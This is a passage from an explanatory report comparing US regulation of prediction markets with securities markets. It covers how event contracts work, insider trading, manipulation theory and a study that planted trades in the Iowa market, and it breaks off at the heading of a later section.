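# Regulating prediction markets and securities markets: how far manipulation spreads, what can be audited, and insider trading

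## How shares and event contracts trade, and who supervises them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event might be a Federal Reserve interest rate cut or a candidate's election win. For years American prediction markets were small, like the one professors at the University of Iowa run for teaching and research, which caps how much each trader can risk. Now commercial exchanges sell event contracts to the general public, and people can buy company shares and a contract on a football game in a single brokerage app such as Robinhood.

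US regulators oversee prediction markets using a commodities statute that once dealt mostly with crops and insider-trading doctrines that courts developed for company shares. Regulators and scholars disagree about how many of the stock-market rules suit prediction markets. Some of the disagreement is about gambling, but much of it is about how the contracts work.

### What a buyer gets

A share is part ownership of a company, with a claim on its future profits. Its value depends on many years of those profits, and there is no date on which everyone learns what it was really worth. The company decides how many shares exist. Most trading after that moves existing shares between holders, and all holders gain when the company does well.

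An event contract has no company behind it and is created when two traders take opposite sides. Suppose one trader will pay 60 cents for a Yes contract on a Fed rate cut, and another 40 cents for a No. The two bids add up to $1, so the exchange matches them, takes the dollar, and creates one Yes contract and one No contract. The Yes holder collects the dollar if the Fed cuts rates, and the No holder collects it otherwise. Apart from the exchange's fee, one side's gain is the other's loss.

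Either trader can sell before the Fed decides. If the Yes holder sells to a third person at 75 cents, the contract changes hands. If both holders sell at prices that again add up to $1, the exchange cancels the pair and pays out the dollar. The number of contracts therefore rises and falls with demand.

Traders also pay in full at the start. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the contracts as fully collateralized, which means that the exchange already holds the money it will owe the winner. Traders therefore cannot lose more than the purchase price or default on a loss. A short seller in the stock market has no such limit, because they sell borrowed shares and must later buy them back at whatever they then cost. The limit in event markets reflects current practice and could change. In March 2026 the Commodity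 Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that supervises derivatives, asked the public whether it should allow trading on margin, where traders put down only part of the money.

Ordinary users often trade against professionals. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026), a survey for the American Institute for Boys and Men, explains the role of market makers, the firms or skilled individuals who keep standing offers to buy and sell so that others can trade at once. These offers are risky because the first person to hear that a star basketball player is hurt, for example, can trade at the old price before the market maker withdraws it. Sportsbooks protect themselves by limiting customers who win too often. Market makers on an exchange cannot do this, so they are likely to be among the first to lose money to someone with inside information.

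### Why the price looks like a probability

To a trader who thinks the event has probability *q*, a Yes contract is worth *q* × $1 + (1 − *q*) × $0, or *q* dollars, on average. At a price of *p* dollars, the expected profit is *q* − *p* on Yes and *p* − *q* on No, so the trader should expect to gain by buying Yes if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and No if they think it is less likely. Buying on both sides pushes the price toward a level where the two balance. People read that level as the market's estimate, so a price of 60 cents means roughly a 60% chance.

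The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) treats a contract's price as a rough probability only in liquid markets, where enough orders are waiting that a single trade barely moves the price. Fees also distort the implied probability. Gerlacher and Cohen cite a calculation by the statistician Harry Crane that differences in fees spread Kamala Harris's implied chance of winning the 2024 election from about 46% to 52% across four markets, a gap large enough to change who appeared to be ahead.

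An event contract ends in settlement, a step that an ordinary share never goes through. The contract's terms name a resolution source, such as a government statistic, a sports league's official data or a published ruling, and the exchange pays according to it. In March 2026, CFTC staff warned exchanges that a promise to settle on a "consensus of yet-to-be-determined sources" might not meet their legal duties, and encouraged them to use official league data for sports. The contract settles at $1 or nothing whatever its earlier price, so anyone who holds it to the end is paid according to the event, provided that the source reports the event correctly.

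### Registered exchanges and on-chain venues

Kalshi is the largest registered exchange for event contracts. The CFTC licensed it in 2020 as a designated contract market, the legal category for a derivatives exchange open to the public. Like other registered exchanges, it knows its customers' identities.

Polymarket's international market settles trades on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Traders appear there only as wallets, strings of characters with no name attached. In Stanford's interview *Prediction markets are surging*, the former securities regulator Joseph Grundfest points out that this market does not apply American-style identity checks. It is formally closed to people in the United States, but Americans get in with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Grundfest adds that most of the troubling leaks about national security have turned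 up on Polymarket rather than Kalshi because it is easier to stay anonymous on Polymarket.

By Gerlacher and Cohen's figures, the two companies were about the same size in 2025, with $23.8 billion of trading on Kalshi and over $27 billion on Polymarket. Polymarket now runs both kinds of venue, because it has opened a separate US platform that has to follow the same rules as Kalshi. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was also working with the CFTC to bring its main exchange to the United States. In October, however, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) noted a report that the agency had reopened an inquiry into US users' access to Polymarket.

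### Who supervises what

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises securities, which include shares and bonds. A company that sells shares to the public must register with the SEC and keep publishing its accounts, so it has a duty to keep investors informed. Event contracts have no equivalent company behind them. The exchange writes the contract, and people who learn the outcome early usually have no duty to the traders.

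The CFTC supervises derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the level of interest rates. Congress created the agency in 1974 and gave it exclusive authority over futures. That authority is broad because the law's definition of a commodity covers nearly everything except onions and motion-picture box-office receipts. In 2010 Congress extended the agency's exclusive authority to swaps, which the statute defines broadly enough to include contracts that pay out depending on whether an economically significant event occurs. The CFTC claims authority over event contracts on that basis. Several states dispute the claim for sports contracts, which they regard as gambling, and courts have split.

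Some event contracts may count as security-based swaps, which the SEC regulates rather than the CFTC. This question came up as early as 1993, when CFTC staff agreed to leave the Iowa market alone but referred the matter of its contracts on companies' earnings per share to the SEC's staff. The division matters for insider trading. Someone who learns early that a merger is coming could buy the target's shares, which would fall under the SEC, or a Yes contract on the merger, which might fall under the CFTC. Evidence of trading on the same secret would then be in different places.

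In both systems, exchanges are the first to police trading. Stock exchanges write and enforce rules for their members under SEC oversight, alongside the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. A registered event-contract exchange must list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. It must also enforce its contract terms, watch trading for price distortion and interference with settlement, and keep audit trails, which are time-stamped records of orders and trades that investigators use to reconstruct what happened. Kalshi, one of these exchanges, fined and suspended the traders in two insider-trading cases that the CFTC publicized in February 2026.

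There are reasons to doubt this arrangement. Like a stock exchange, an event-contract exchange earns fees on the trading it polices, but Kalshi also has an affiliated trading team that makes markets on its platform. A co-founder says Kalshi keeps the exchange and the trading team strictly separate. Gerlacher and Cohen think someone should survey how well such separations work. An event-contract exchange also has to do more of the supervision than a stock exchange does, because customers usually trade on it directly. A stock order normally passes through a broker, which keeps its own records and has a duty to know the customer. Some event-contract orders also come through brokers, notably Robinhood.

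### Listing a contract without asking first

Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract. Since then, it has been able to self-certify by filing a statement that the contract complies with the law, along with an explanation. The CFTC must receive the filing at least one business day before trading starts. An exchange can still choose to ask for approval in advance.

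The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, describes what the agency can do after an exchange self-certifies an event contract. Staff can question the exchange, and about 14% of self-certified event contracts drew this kind of extra review over the preceding year. The commission can suspend a listing while it pursues a false certification, or bring an enforcement case. It can also open a 90-day review of a contract that involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity, and then forbid the contract. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the commission approved the final rule on December 4, and that the 90-day review must now begin within ten days of listing.

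An event contract can trade while the CFTC is still reviewing it. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend trading in them. The exchange refused, and the commission ultimately took no action to bar the contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). A company selling shares to the public for the first time, by contrast, cannot sell them until its registration takes effect.

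Self-certification suited a time when registered exchanges listed few new event contracts. They listed about five a year between 2006 and 2020, but 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

### How big the market is

The CFTC's June proposal put trading on registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion for 2025, less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $31 trillion futures market that the agency oversees. Trading has grown sharply since then. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Gouker's account, about six times its total for all of 2025. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) attributes the industry-wide figure in its title to a16z crypto, an arm of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The October total was 58% higher than September's and exceeded the total for 2024 and 2025 combined.

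Andreessen Horowitz invests in the sector, so a second source is useful. The 58% rise implies a September total of about $78 billion, or some $18 billion a week. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports a consistent figure, a little more than that for one week late in the month, with Kalshi accounting for 80.5% of it.

Volume figures overstate how much money people have at stake. Exchanges count each contract at its full $1 value, so a trader who spends five cents on a long shot adds a dollar to volume, and the same contract adds another dollar if someone trades it again. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an estimate by the research firm Eilers and Krejcik that US prediction markets took in about $2 billion in March 2026, measured the way a sportsbook counts its bets. Kalshi's sports contracts alone had almost $10 billion of volume that month. The gap has probably widened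 since, because about $68 billion of Kalshi's third-quarter volume involved parlays, which tend to be cheap because they pay only if several things all happen.

Sports accounted for more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's spring briefing. Trading on elections, the subject that made these markets famous, has shrunk. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Radde, 2026), reports $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on those of 2024. Some of that drop was to be expected, because a midterm is a smaller event than a presidential race.

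### What can go wrong, and how to judge it

Insider trading involves material nonpublic information, which is information that the public doesn't have and that would change the price if it were known. Examples are an unannounced merger for a stock and the Fed's decision an hour before its release for an event contract. Having such information is not an offense, and the law in neither market forbids all trading on it. In derivatives cases, prosecutors and regulators mostly rely on the misappropriation theory, under which it is illegal to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty owed to the person or body it came from.

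Manipulation covers several practices. Trade-based manipulation moves a price through buying and selling alone, such as by buying enough of a weak candidate's Yes contracts to make the race look close. Information-based manipulation moves a price by spreading false statements, such as a fake takeover rumor or injury report. Wash trading, in which someone trades with an accomplice or between their own accounts, creates false volume that makes an inactive market look busy.

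Two other kinds of manipulation matter much more for event contracts than for shares. Outcome manipulation, which legal writers also call action-based manipulation, means changing the event itself so that a contract pays. Grundfest gives the example of point shaving in basketball, where a gambler bribes a player to underperform and then bets accordingly. Bets on one player's statistics are easier to fix than bets on the game, and Grundfest thinks prediction markets are offering more and more of these narrow contracts. Settlement manipulation means interfering with the price, source or ruling that decides how the contract pays, without changing the event.

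How much this should worry a regulator depends first on who loses, how much they lose, and how far the damage spreads beyond the two sides of the trade. A false share price can mislead a pension fund, or a bank that has lent against the stock. A false price on an awards-show contract may hurt only whoever took the other side, but a false price on an election contract could mislead many more people if newspapers quote it.

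Abuses also differ in auditability, meaning how well investigators can reconstruct them afterwards. This depends partly on whether trades are visible and whether traders can be identified. Everyone can see every trade on a public blockchain, while only the exchange and the authorities have the full record of trades on Kalshi or a stock exchange. However, brokers and registered exchanges know who their customers are, whereas a blockchain shows only wallets. The CFTC is tightening identification requirements for registered venues. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that event contracts will move to the reporting system for futures on January 29, 2027, and that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities.

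Even a complete trading record that names the trader does not prove insider trading, because it does not show what the trader knew, where the knowledge came from, or whether using it broke a duty. For shares, investigators can often start from a short list of people who knew about a deal. For an event contract, that list might include soldiers, film editors or a candidate's relatives.

Around the turn of 2026, someone using a wallet on Polymarket's international market bought heavily into contracts on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. After US forces captured Maduro on January 3, the wallet collected more than $400,000. The purchases were publicly visible throughout, but the buyer's name was not public until the authorities arrested a US Special Forces soldier. The charge depends on the soldier having known of the operation from classified information and having had a duty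 to keep it secret, neither of which is recorded on any ledger.

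## Economic theory: who is harmed in each market

The Maduro wallet's profit of roughly $400,000 came from the traders who sold it Yes contracts at about seven cents each. It is less clear whether anyone else lost. When a company director makes the same profit by buying shares ahead of a takeover, economists can name several other losers, including the company that wanted the takeover kept secret.

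The law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue that this difference should change the rules. In stock markets, they say, regulators need to police insider trading strictly but can worry less about manipulation, which is rare there and mostly corrects itself. They would reverse these priorities for event markets. Trading in breach of a duty would still be illegal, but regulators would otherwise leave informed traders alone and concentrate on contracts whose outcome a trader can fix.

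### A claim on a company and a side bet

US shares are worth about $60 trillion. Macey and Enriques compare this with the open contracts on the US platforms of Kalshi and Polymarket, which were worth less than $500 million in mid-2026, a ratio of more than 100,000 to one. Their figure for open contracts comes from the data firm Allium and is almost certainly out of date. Allium's *Kalshi vs Polymarket* describes Polymarket's US platform as a small part of the whole, yet that platform alone held about $360 million of open contracts on November 27, up 53% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket U.S. Market Open Interest Stands Near $360 Million* (2026).

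Even if the number of open contracts grew tenfold, shares would still be 12,000 times larger. A better objection is that this number covers only one moment, and event contracts open and close very fast. Someone who loses $100 on Sunday's game and another $100 on Monday's never has more than $100 at stake, but is $200 poorer. Customers' losses over a year can therefore be many times what they hold on any one day.

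The professors' main point is that securities markets affect which companies get money to invest. American non-financial companies get about three quarters of their financing by selling shares, bonds and other securities, and 58% of households own shares. A company's share price sets the terms on which it can raise more money or fend off a takeover, so if the price is wrong, a bad company may build a factory that a good one should have built.

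Event contracts move money between traders without raising any for businesses, so Macey and Enriques call every contract a side bet. Outsiders benefit only from its price, a forecast that journalists, campaigns and businesses can read for free. Macey and Enriques regard this forecast as a real but modest public good.

Futures are side bets too, and economists value them because they let a farmer or an airline pass on a risk. Macey and Enriques reply that few businesses use event contracts that way, because the markets are too thin and a contract pays on an outside event rather than on the firm's actual loss. There is some evidence that this is changing, though it is hard to say how much. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are testing models there and brokers are arranging some real hedges, but an economist it cites thinks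 that parlays account for most of the growth. Macey and Enriques themselves would keep contracts on Federal Reserve decisions because people need to hedge interest-rate risk, which fits poorly with the idea that these markets produce only a price.

### Four harms of insider trading

Macey and Enriques look for harm that spreads beyond the people who trade with an insider. They don't count unfairness as a harm, because one side of almost every trade knows more than the other, and a rule against that would forbid research as well as the theft of information. Nor does an insider hurt everyone on the other side. Someone who was going to sell anyway gets a slightly better price because the insider is buying. The losers are market makers and people who trade only because of the insider's order. Macey and Enriques find four kinds of wider harm in the stock market.

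Insider trading can take valuable information from the company that paid for it. A company planning a takeover spends money working out which targets are cheap. If an employee buys the target's shares first, the price rises and the research is worth less, so companies that expect leaks will do less research. The same harm can arise from contracts on corporate events, such as whether SpaceX and Tesla will merge by the end of 2026, but these are a tiny part of prediction markets. The harm mostly disappears for other contracts. Prosecutors accuse a Google engineer of making about $1.2 million by trading on the company's unreleased search rankings. Google plainly wanted the rankings kept secret, but it is unlikely to stop compiling them because an employee won bets.

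Trading can also expose a company's plans. In the 1960s, insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought its shares after it had struck a huge ore deposit but before it had finished buying the surrounding land. Landowners who noticed the share purchases could have asked for higher prices. Macey and Enriques see no real equivalent in event markets, again apart from corporate contracts, because these markets exist to reveal information through prices, even when it is secret. In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, the contract on the eventual winner rose from a few cents to more than 70. Macey and Enriques say the market was working as it should, and regard the leak as a problem for the Norwegian institution that failed to keep its secret.

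The Nobel case is easy because the committee lost only a surprise. A government that expects an attack could react to a suspicious jump in a contract on its own fall, just as the landowners in Texas Gulf Sulphur could have reacted to a jump in the company's shares. The Maduro trades seem to have had little effect on the price, so they are unlikely to have warned anyone, but a warning of this kind could put soldiers' lives at risk, whereas in Texas Gulf Sulphur it would have affected land prices. The professors treat the Maduro trade as a grave breach of public trust. They would also keep contracts off exchanges when the event gives people strong reasons to disclose secrets, which comes close to accepting that trading on secrets can cause this kind of harm.

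Insider trading can distort how managers behave. Managers who may trade on what they know can profit from bad news as easily as from good by selling short. This gives them a reason to prefer volatile projects and to delay releasing news while they build a position. Macey and Enriques think critics overstate this problem, because managers have their careers tied to one company and tend to be more cautious than shareholders would like. A chance to bet against the company might make them bolder.

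Limiting the harm in event markets to corporate contracts seems too narrow. Jindra and Golemac (2026), in *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?*, point out that informed traders may delay or hasten an announcement, or change its wording, to suit their positions. A campaign aide or a ministry official can do this as easily as a finance director, and the harm would then fall on voters and employers rather than shareholders.

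The remaining harm is that insiders widen the spread, the gap between the prices at which a market maker buys and sells. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and one trader in ten already knows whether it will. The other nine buy or sell at random. Insiders buy only if the event is going to happen, so the chance of Yes given a request to buy is 55%, and the market maker has to charge 55 cents to break even. At that price it gains 5 cents on average from each uninformed buyer and loses 45 cents to each insider, and nine uninformed buyers arrive for every insider. By the same reasoning, it can pay only 45 cents when it buys. In this simple case, the spread in dollars equals the share of traders who know the outcome.

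This harm applies fully to event markets, and an insider may cause even more of it there. Advance word of a takeover might earn an insider 30% on the shares. Someone who knows how an event will turn out doubles their money by buying a $1 contract at 50 cents, and multiplies it more than tenfold by buying at eight cents.

The effect of insider trading depends heavily on how much ordinary trading a contract attracts. *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by economists at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, draws on the standard models of informed trading. In these models, a lone insider trades gradually to hide among ordinary orders, while several insiders with the same secret race each other and move the price quickly. Ordinary trading dilutes the effect in both cases, so the 2024 presidential contracts could absorb insiders that would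 overwhelm a contract on an obscure official's speech.

Macey and Enriques accept that spreads widen but deny that it matters much. In the stock market, savers and companies bear the cost. In event markets, they say, a recreational bettor loses some entertainment, and the remedy is to tell people what kind of venue they are using. Exchanges depend on trading fees, so they have their own reasons to stop customers from being cheated.

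### Whether insiders make the price better

If an event market produces only a forecast, people who know the answer should be welcome to trade. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted prediction markets for nearly 40 years, told Fortune (2026), "You want them trading." The theory behind this comes from Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who pointed out in 1980 that nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected all information. Informed traders must therefore earn a return on their research, which comes from less informed traders.

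Some informed traders clearly earn their profits by gathering information. A French trader known as Theo reportedly commissioned private polls before the 2024 presidential election and made more than $80 million. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes another trader who flew to San Francisco before the 2026 Super Bowl, timed the national anthem rehearsals from outside the stadium, and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on the anthem's length. Neither would have gone to the trouble without the prospect of profit.

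Samuel and colleagues draw the line at employees who trade on secrets from work, because these employees made no effort to get the information and their profits don't pay for any research. Such trades still make the price more accurate, but often only for a short time. The Nobel Prize leak produced a good forecast only a few hours before the committee announced the winner. A leak would be more useful if it came months ahead, or if the public would otherwise never have learned the information.

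The evidence from the stock market is mixed. Jindra and Golemac review studies in which insider trading speeds up price adjustment, and one in which prices barely react or even move the wrong way, particularly when insiders disguise their trades. In countries that enforce insider-trading law more strictly, insiders trade less before companies publish their earnings, and prices respond more strongly when the figures come out.

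Grossman and Stiglitz's argument also implies that if there are too many informed traders, everyone else does best to leave, and then nobody is left to pay for the research. The exchanges appear to agree. In comments to the CFTC, quoted by Samuel and colleagues, they warned that uninformed participants who feel preyed upon "widen their spreads or withdraw from the market entirely."

Insider trading may also make the forecast less accurate, which is a more serious problem for Macey and Enriques than the loss of some entertainment. In the earlier example, the market maker buys the contract at 45 cents and sells it at 55. A careful pollster who discovers that the true chance is 53% can't profit from buying at 55, so the price never reflects the discovery. Insiders and researchers both profit from ordinary traders' losses, so the more insiders take, the less is left to pay for polls. None of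 this applies to contracts whose outcome nobody could know early, such as one on next month's weather. When many people could know the outcome early, insiders may make the price more accurate in the last hours and less accurate in the weeks before.

One proposal is to let the exchanges decide whom to exclude. This is reasonable for Kalshi but much weaker for an on-chain venue, which can't tell whether a trader is a pollster or a colonel.

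### Corners, squeezes and closing prices

Macey and Enriques want regulators to focus on manipulation, but they set aside most of the techniques known from the stock market. The most famous of these depend on scarcity. In a corner, a trader buys nearly all of a company's shares that are available for trading. Short sellers, who must buy shares to replace the ones they borrowed, then have to pay the price that trader sets, which is called a squeeze.

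Nobody can corner Yes contracts, because anyone with a dollar can have more of them created. On the Iowa market, traders can buy a bundle of one Yes and one No for exactly $1. Suppose someone bids Yes up to 90 cents on an event with a 40% chance of happening. Another trader can buy a bundle, sell the Yes for 90 cents, and keep a No that cost them 10 cents and is worth 60 on average. On Kalshi, a trader gets the same result by bidding 10 cents for a No, and the exchange matches that bid with the 90-cent bid for Yes. To hold the price up, the would-be cornerer must keep buying for as long as others keep doing this. Traders on the other side are never forced to buy contracts back at the inflated price, because they have borrowed nothing and have already paid in full.

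Even if the supply of contracts is unlimited, nobody may be watching an obscure contract at night to take the other side of a trade, so a clearly wrong price can last for a while. Requiring traders to pay in full also helps prevent squeezes. If the CFTC allowed margin trading, an exchange could force a trader who ran short of money to close out at a bad moment, and something like a squeeze would become possible again.

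Marking the close, another old trick, means buying shares in the last minutes of the day to raise the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. An event contract has no closing price to push up. Macey and Enriques make an exception for contracts that settle on a price in another market. For example, someone who holds a contract on the price of Bitcoin at noon can try to move the price of Bitcoin at that time. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models this kind of manipulation theoretically and finds that the damage spreads to the market for the underlying asset and is smaller for contracts that run longer.

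Wash trading still happens in prediction markets, but for a different purpose. Fake volume has little effect on the price because it can't make a contract scarce, but some crypto platforms reward active users with tokens, and high volume impresses the press and investors. False statements can move prices in either market, and the professors see them as ordinary fraud.

### The cost of moving a price

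The remaining method, and the simplest, is to buy until the price reaches the level the manipulator wants. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning and the Yes contract trades at 40 cents. A wealthy supporter buys 1,000,000 contracts at an average of 48 cents, spending $480,000 and driving the price up to 56 cents. The contracts pay $1 million if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so their expected value is $400,000 and the supporter's expected loss is $80,000. Traders on the other side paid an average of 52 cents for No contracts with an expected value of 60 cents, so their combined expected gain is the same $80,000.

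A supporter who has pushed up the price can't avoid a loss by selling early unless other people have been taken in, because the price falls again as the supporter sells. Macey and Enriques conclude that this kind of manipulation usually defeats itself. The settlement date helps because a false price can't last beyond it, whereas shares have no date that forces them to their true value. Macey and Enriques doubt that such manipulation is profitable in the stock market either, unless the manipulator also lies or has monopoly power.

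By this arithmetic, the supporter loses money in the market but may not mind. A campaign that expects donations to follow a close race may regard $80,000 as cheap advertising. The other traders then profit, and if anyone is harmed, it is the donors and newspaper readers who took the price seriously and never traded. The professors themselves say the market is supposed to serve these people.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the possibility that a distorted price could influence the election it is meant to forecast. Stiglitz warned in 2003, in a remark quoted in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), that a manipulated market with few participants could give "a false sense of security." Distrust can also do harm. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation underused prices that were sound.

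Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, study this sort of trader, who cares about the price for its own sake. They start from the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In the basic version, one trader knows what the asset is worth, and others buy and sell at random for reasons of their own. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value.

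More random trading hides the informed trader's orders better, but the informed trader responds by trading more. These two effects cancel, so the price removes half of the uncertainty about the asset's value, measured as variance, however much random trading there is. The informed trader's average profit is *ab*/2, where *a* is the standard deviation of the asset's value and *b* is that of the random orders, so doubling *b* doubles the profit.

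Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they know roughly what it might be. They allow for the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading acts like additional random trading. This raises informed traders' profits, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed, and the price can end up more accurate on average than without the manipulator. Hanson summarizes the argument in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he says that manipulators are in essence noise traders, whose trading attracts better-informed people.

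The result depends on conditions that real markets may not meet. Traders have to guess the manipulator's average push on the price correctly. If they expect none, the price will stay distorted until somebody notices. There must also be information for traders to find and enough time to find it. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier draft of the paper, states that the model assumes risk-neutral traders, who will bet on any favorable odds regardless of how much they could lose. People with ordinary savings won't do that against a billionaire. Lastly, the theorem concerns average accuracy, but a campaign may need the price to be wrong only on the night of a debate.

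*How manipulable are prediction markets?* presents a later model in which subsequent trades undo only part of the manipulation. In laboratory tests, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to inform, but *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* found that manipulation attempts did not make observers' forecasts less accurate.

### When a trader decides the event

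Everything that protects an event market from the wealthy supporter depends on settlement, which eventually makes a false price expensive to maintain. But someone who can change the event profits from settlement.

It is very hard for one person to change what a large company is worth. The textbook case is a short seller who burns down the company's warehouse, and Macey and Enriques say that manipulation of this kind is virtually unheard of in the stock market. Someone who sells short $10,000 of shares and then lowers the company's value by 1% makes $100. Options could multiply that profit, but the trader would still have to damage a large company.

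Suppose a baseball pitcher, through a friend, spends $10,000 on contracts at 20 cents that pay $1 if the next pitch is a ball rather than a strike. If enough people take the other side, the friend gets 50,000 contracts, and when the pitcher throws a ball, the profit is $40,000. In general, someone who buys *n* contracts at price *p* and can bring about the event makes *n*(1 − *p*) dollars, before accounting for the expense of acting and the risk of being caught. The pitcher gives up almost nothing by throwing one ball on purpose, and it looks like any other bad pitch.

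Well-informed traders don't correct the problem either. If they hear that the event is rigged, they will also buy Yes, and the price will be an accurate forecast of a rigged outcome.

Macey and Enriques, like Grundfest, worry most about narrow contracts. They contrast a team's record over a season, which no one player controls, with a single substitution or a referee's next call. The chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange once ended an earnings call by reading out every word that people had bet on. Macey and Enriques call such contracts corruption-prone, and their remedy, borrowed from insurance law, is mostly not to list them.

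*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company that runs a market among its own staff on whether a project will finish on time. Each employee privately decides how many contracts to hold and how much effort to spend helping or hindering the project. Employees who are optimistic about the deadline buy Yes contracts and help, while pessimistic ones buy No contracts and hinder the project.

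The two efforts are wasteful because they partly cancel. In the model, a given effort shifts the odds by a fixed proportion, which changes the probability most when it is near 50%. A push that takes a project from 50% to 55% would take one at 10% only to about 12%. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose estimate is closer to 50% therefore has more to gain by pushing and pushes harder. That is the optimist when the market price is below 50 cents and the pessimist when it is above. Trading thus moves the project's probability toward 50%, even though the market appears only to measure it. Price and probability still agree in this model, so checking whether forecasts come true as often as they should would not reveal the tampering.

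In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) model a market in which the people who decide an event can profit together. Alice and Bob each vote 0 or 1, and a contract pays the average of their votes. Before voting, Alice may trade with an automated market maker. Bob may trade after her, but there is some chance he won't turn up to trade. If he doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

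When Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his vote, and her trade reveals what she expects. When he is likely to trade and the market uses one common pricing rule, she instead moves the price from 50 cents to 75 and votes 1. Bob can then raise the price to $1 and also vote 1, and both profit. She stops at 75 because beyond that Bob would earn more by voting 0 and pushing the price back to 50. The 75-cent price reflects how they will split the money and carries almost no information about what either of them believed.

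Even a small chance that Bob will trade can be enough to cause collusion. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob privately favors 1, and she plays honestly only if there is at most a 5% chance that he will trade. The authors call two voters a worst case, and their result applies to a panel of judges, a small committee or two players on a court, but not to a national election. Traders in their model also take their winnings from the market maker, whereas on Kalshi or Polymarket the money would come mostly from other customers.

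How far the damage spreads depends more on the event than on the money staked. Macey and Enriques distinguish manipulation that hurts other traders from manipulation that hurts outsiders. George Santos, the former congressman, traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, and the people he hurt were those who had bet against him. A contract on whether a flight will be canceled or a power grid will fail gives an employee a reason to cause the cancellation or failure, which would harm passengers or households who may never have heard of the contract. Their losses are not limited by the contract's open interest, even if that is only a few thousand dollars.

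*uh oh prediction markets* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, offers some hope that the problem will correct itself. After a few scandals, serious bettors would leave, and the market would no longer have enough money in it to make throwing an election worthwhile. The post adds that sport and politics could be badly harmed in the meantime. The problem is less likely to correct itself for the smallest events, because a pitcher can profit from fixing a single pitch without a deep market, as long as enough people will bet on it.

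## Experiments: what happens when someone tries to move the price

A wealthy supporter who overpays to lift a candidate's price needs it to stay up long enough for donors and journalists to notice. Other traders have a reason to push it back down, but it is unclear from theory alone whether this takes minutes or months. Economists have studied the question by trying to move prices themselves, tracing other people's attempts, and building artificial markets. Some prices recovered within five minutes, and others were still wrong after sixty days.

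### Planted trades in Iowa

During the 2000 presidential campaign, an economist traded on the Iowa market every ten days or so without regard to the candidates' chances. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes the eleven rounds of trades. The economist used the hundredths digit of the previous day's Dow Jones average to choose which party to favor, then usually put $240 into contracts on who would win the popular vote, $120 into contracts on each candidate's share of it, or both. These were large sums for such a small market. The eleven rounds came to $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the two presidential markets.

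Prices moved about 4% in the first half hour. Half of that movement disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. The economist deliberately traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to last, so prices might have recovered faster during the day.

Both kinds of contract depended on the same vote, so real news about a candidate should have moved both prices. When the economist traded in only one, the price of the other barely changed, which suggests that other traders did not mistake the trades for news. Trading in both at once, as someone with real information probably would, left prices about 2% off for around a day.

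Eleven rounds are too few to reveal a small, lasting effect. The price of the winner's contract moved within a 3.8-cent range on an ordinary day, so nobody could have detected a push that left it one cent too high for a month.

The experiment imitated an insider's trades, but the trader had no inside information, so other traders were right to reverse them. The price's quick recovery is therefore reassuring only about trade-based manipulation. Insider trading, or a pitcher throwing a ball on purpose, is different because other traders have no reason to reverse the trades in those cases.

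The worst mispricing in this market was unrelated to the experiment and came on election night. When the television networks announced that George W. Bush had won the Electoral College, the Bush contract rose to almost a dollar, even though it paid on the popular vote, which Al Gore was winning. Traders had apparently misread the terms, and the price took until the next day to correct.

### Partisans in New York, Dublin and Berlin

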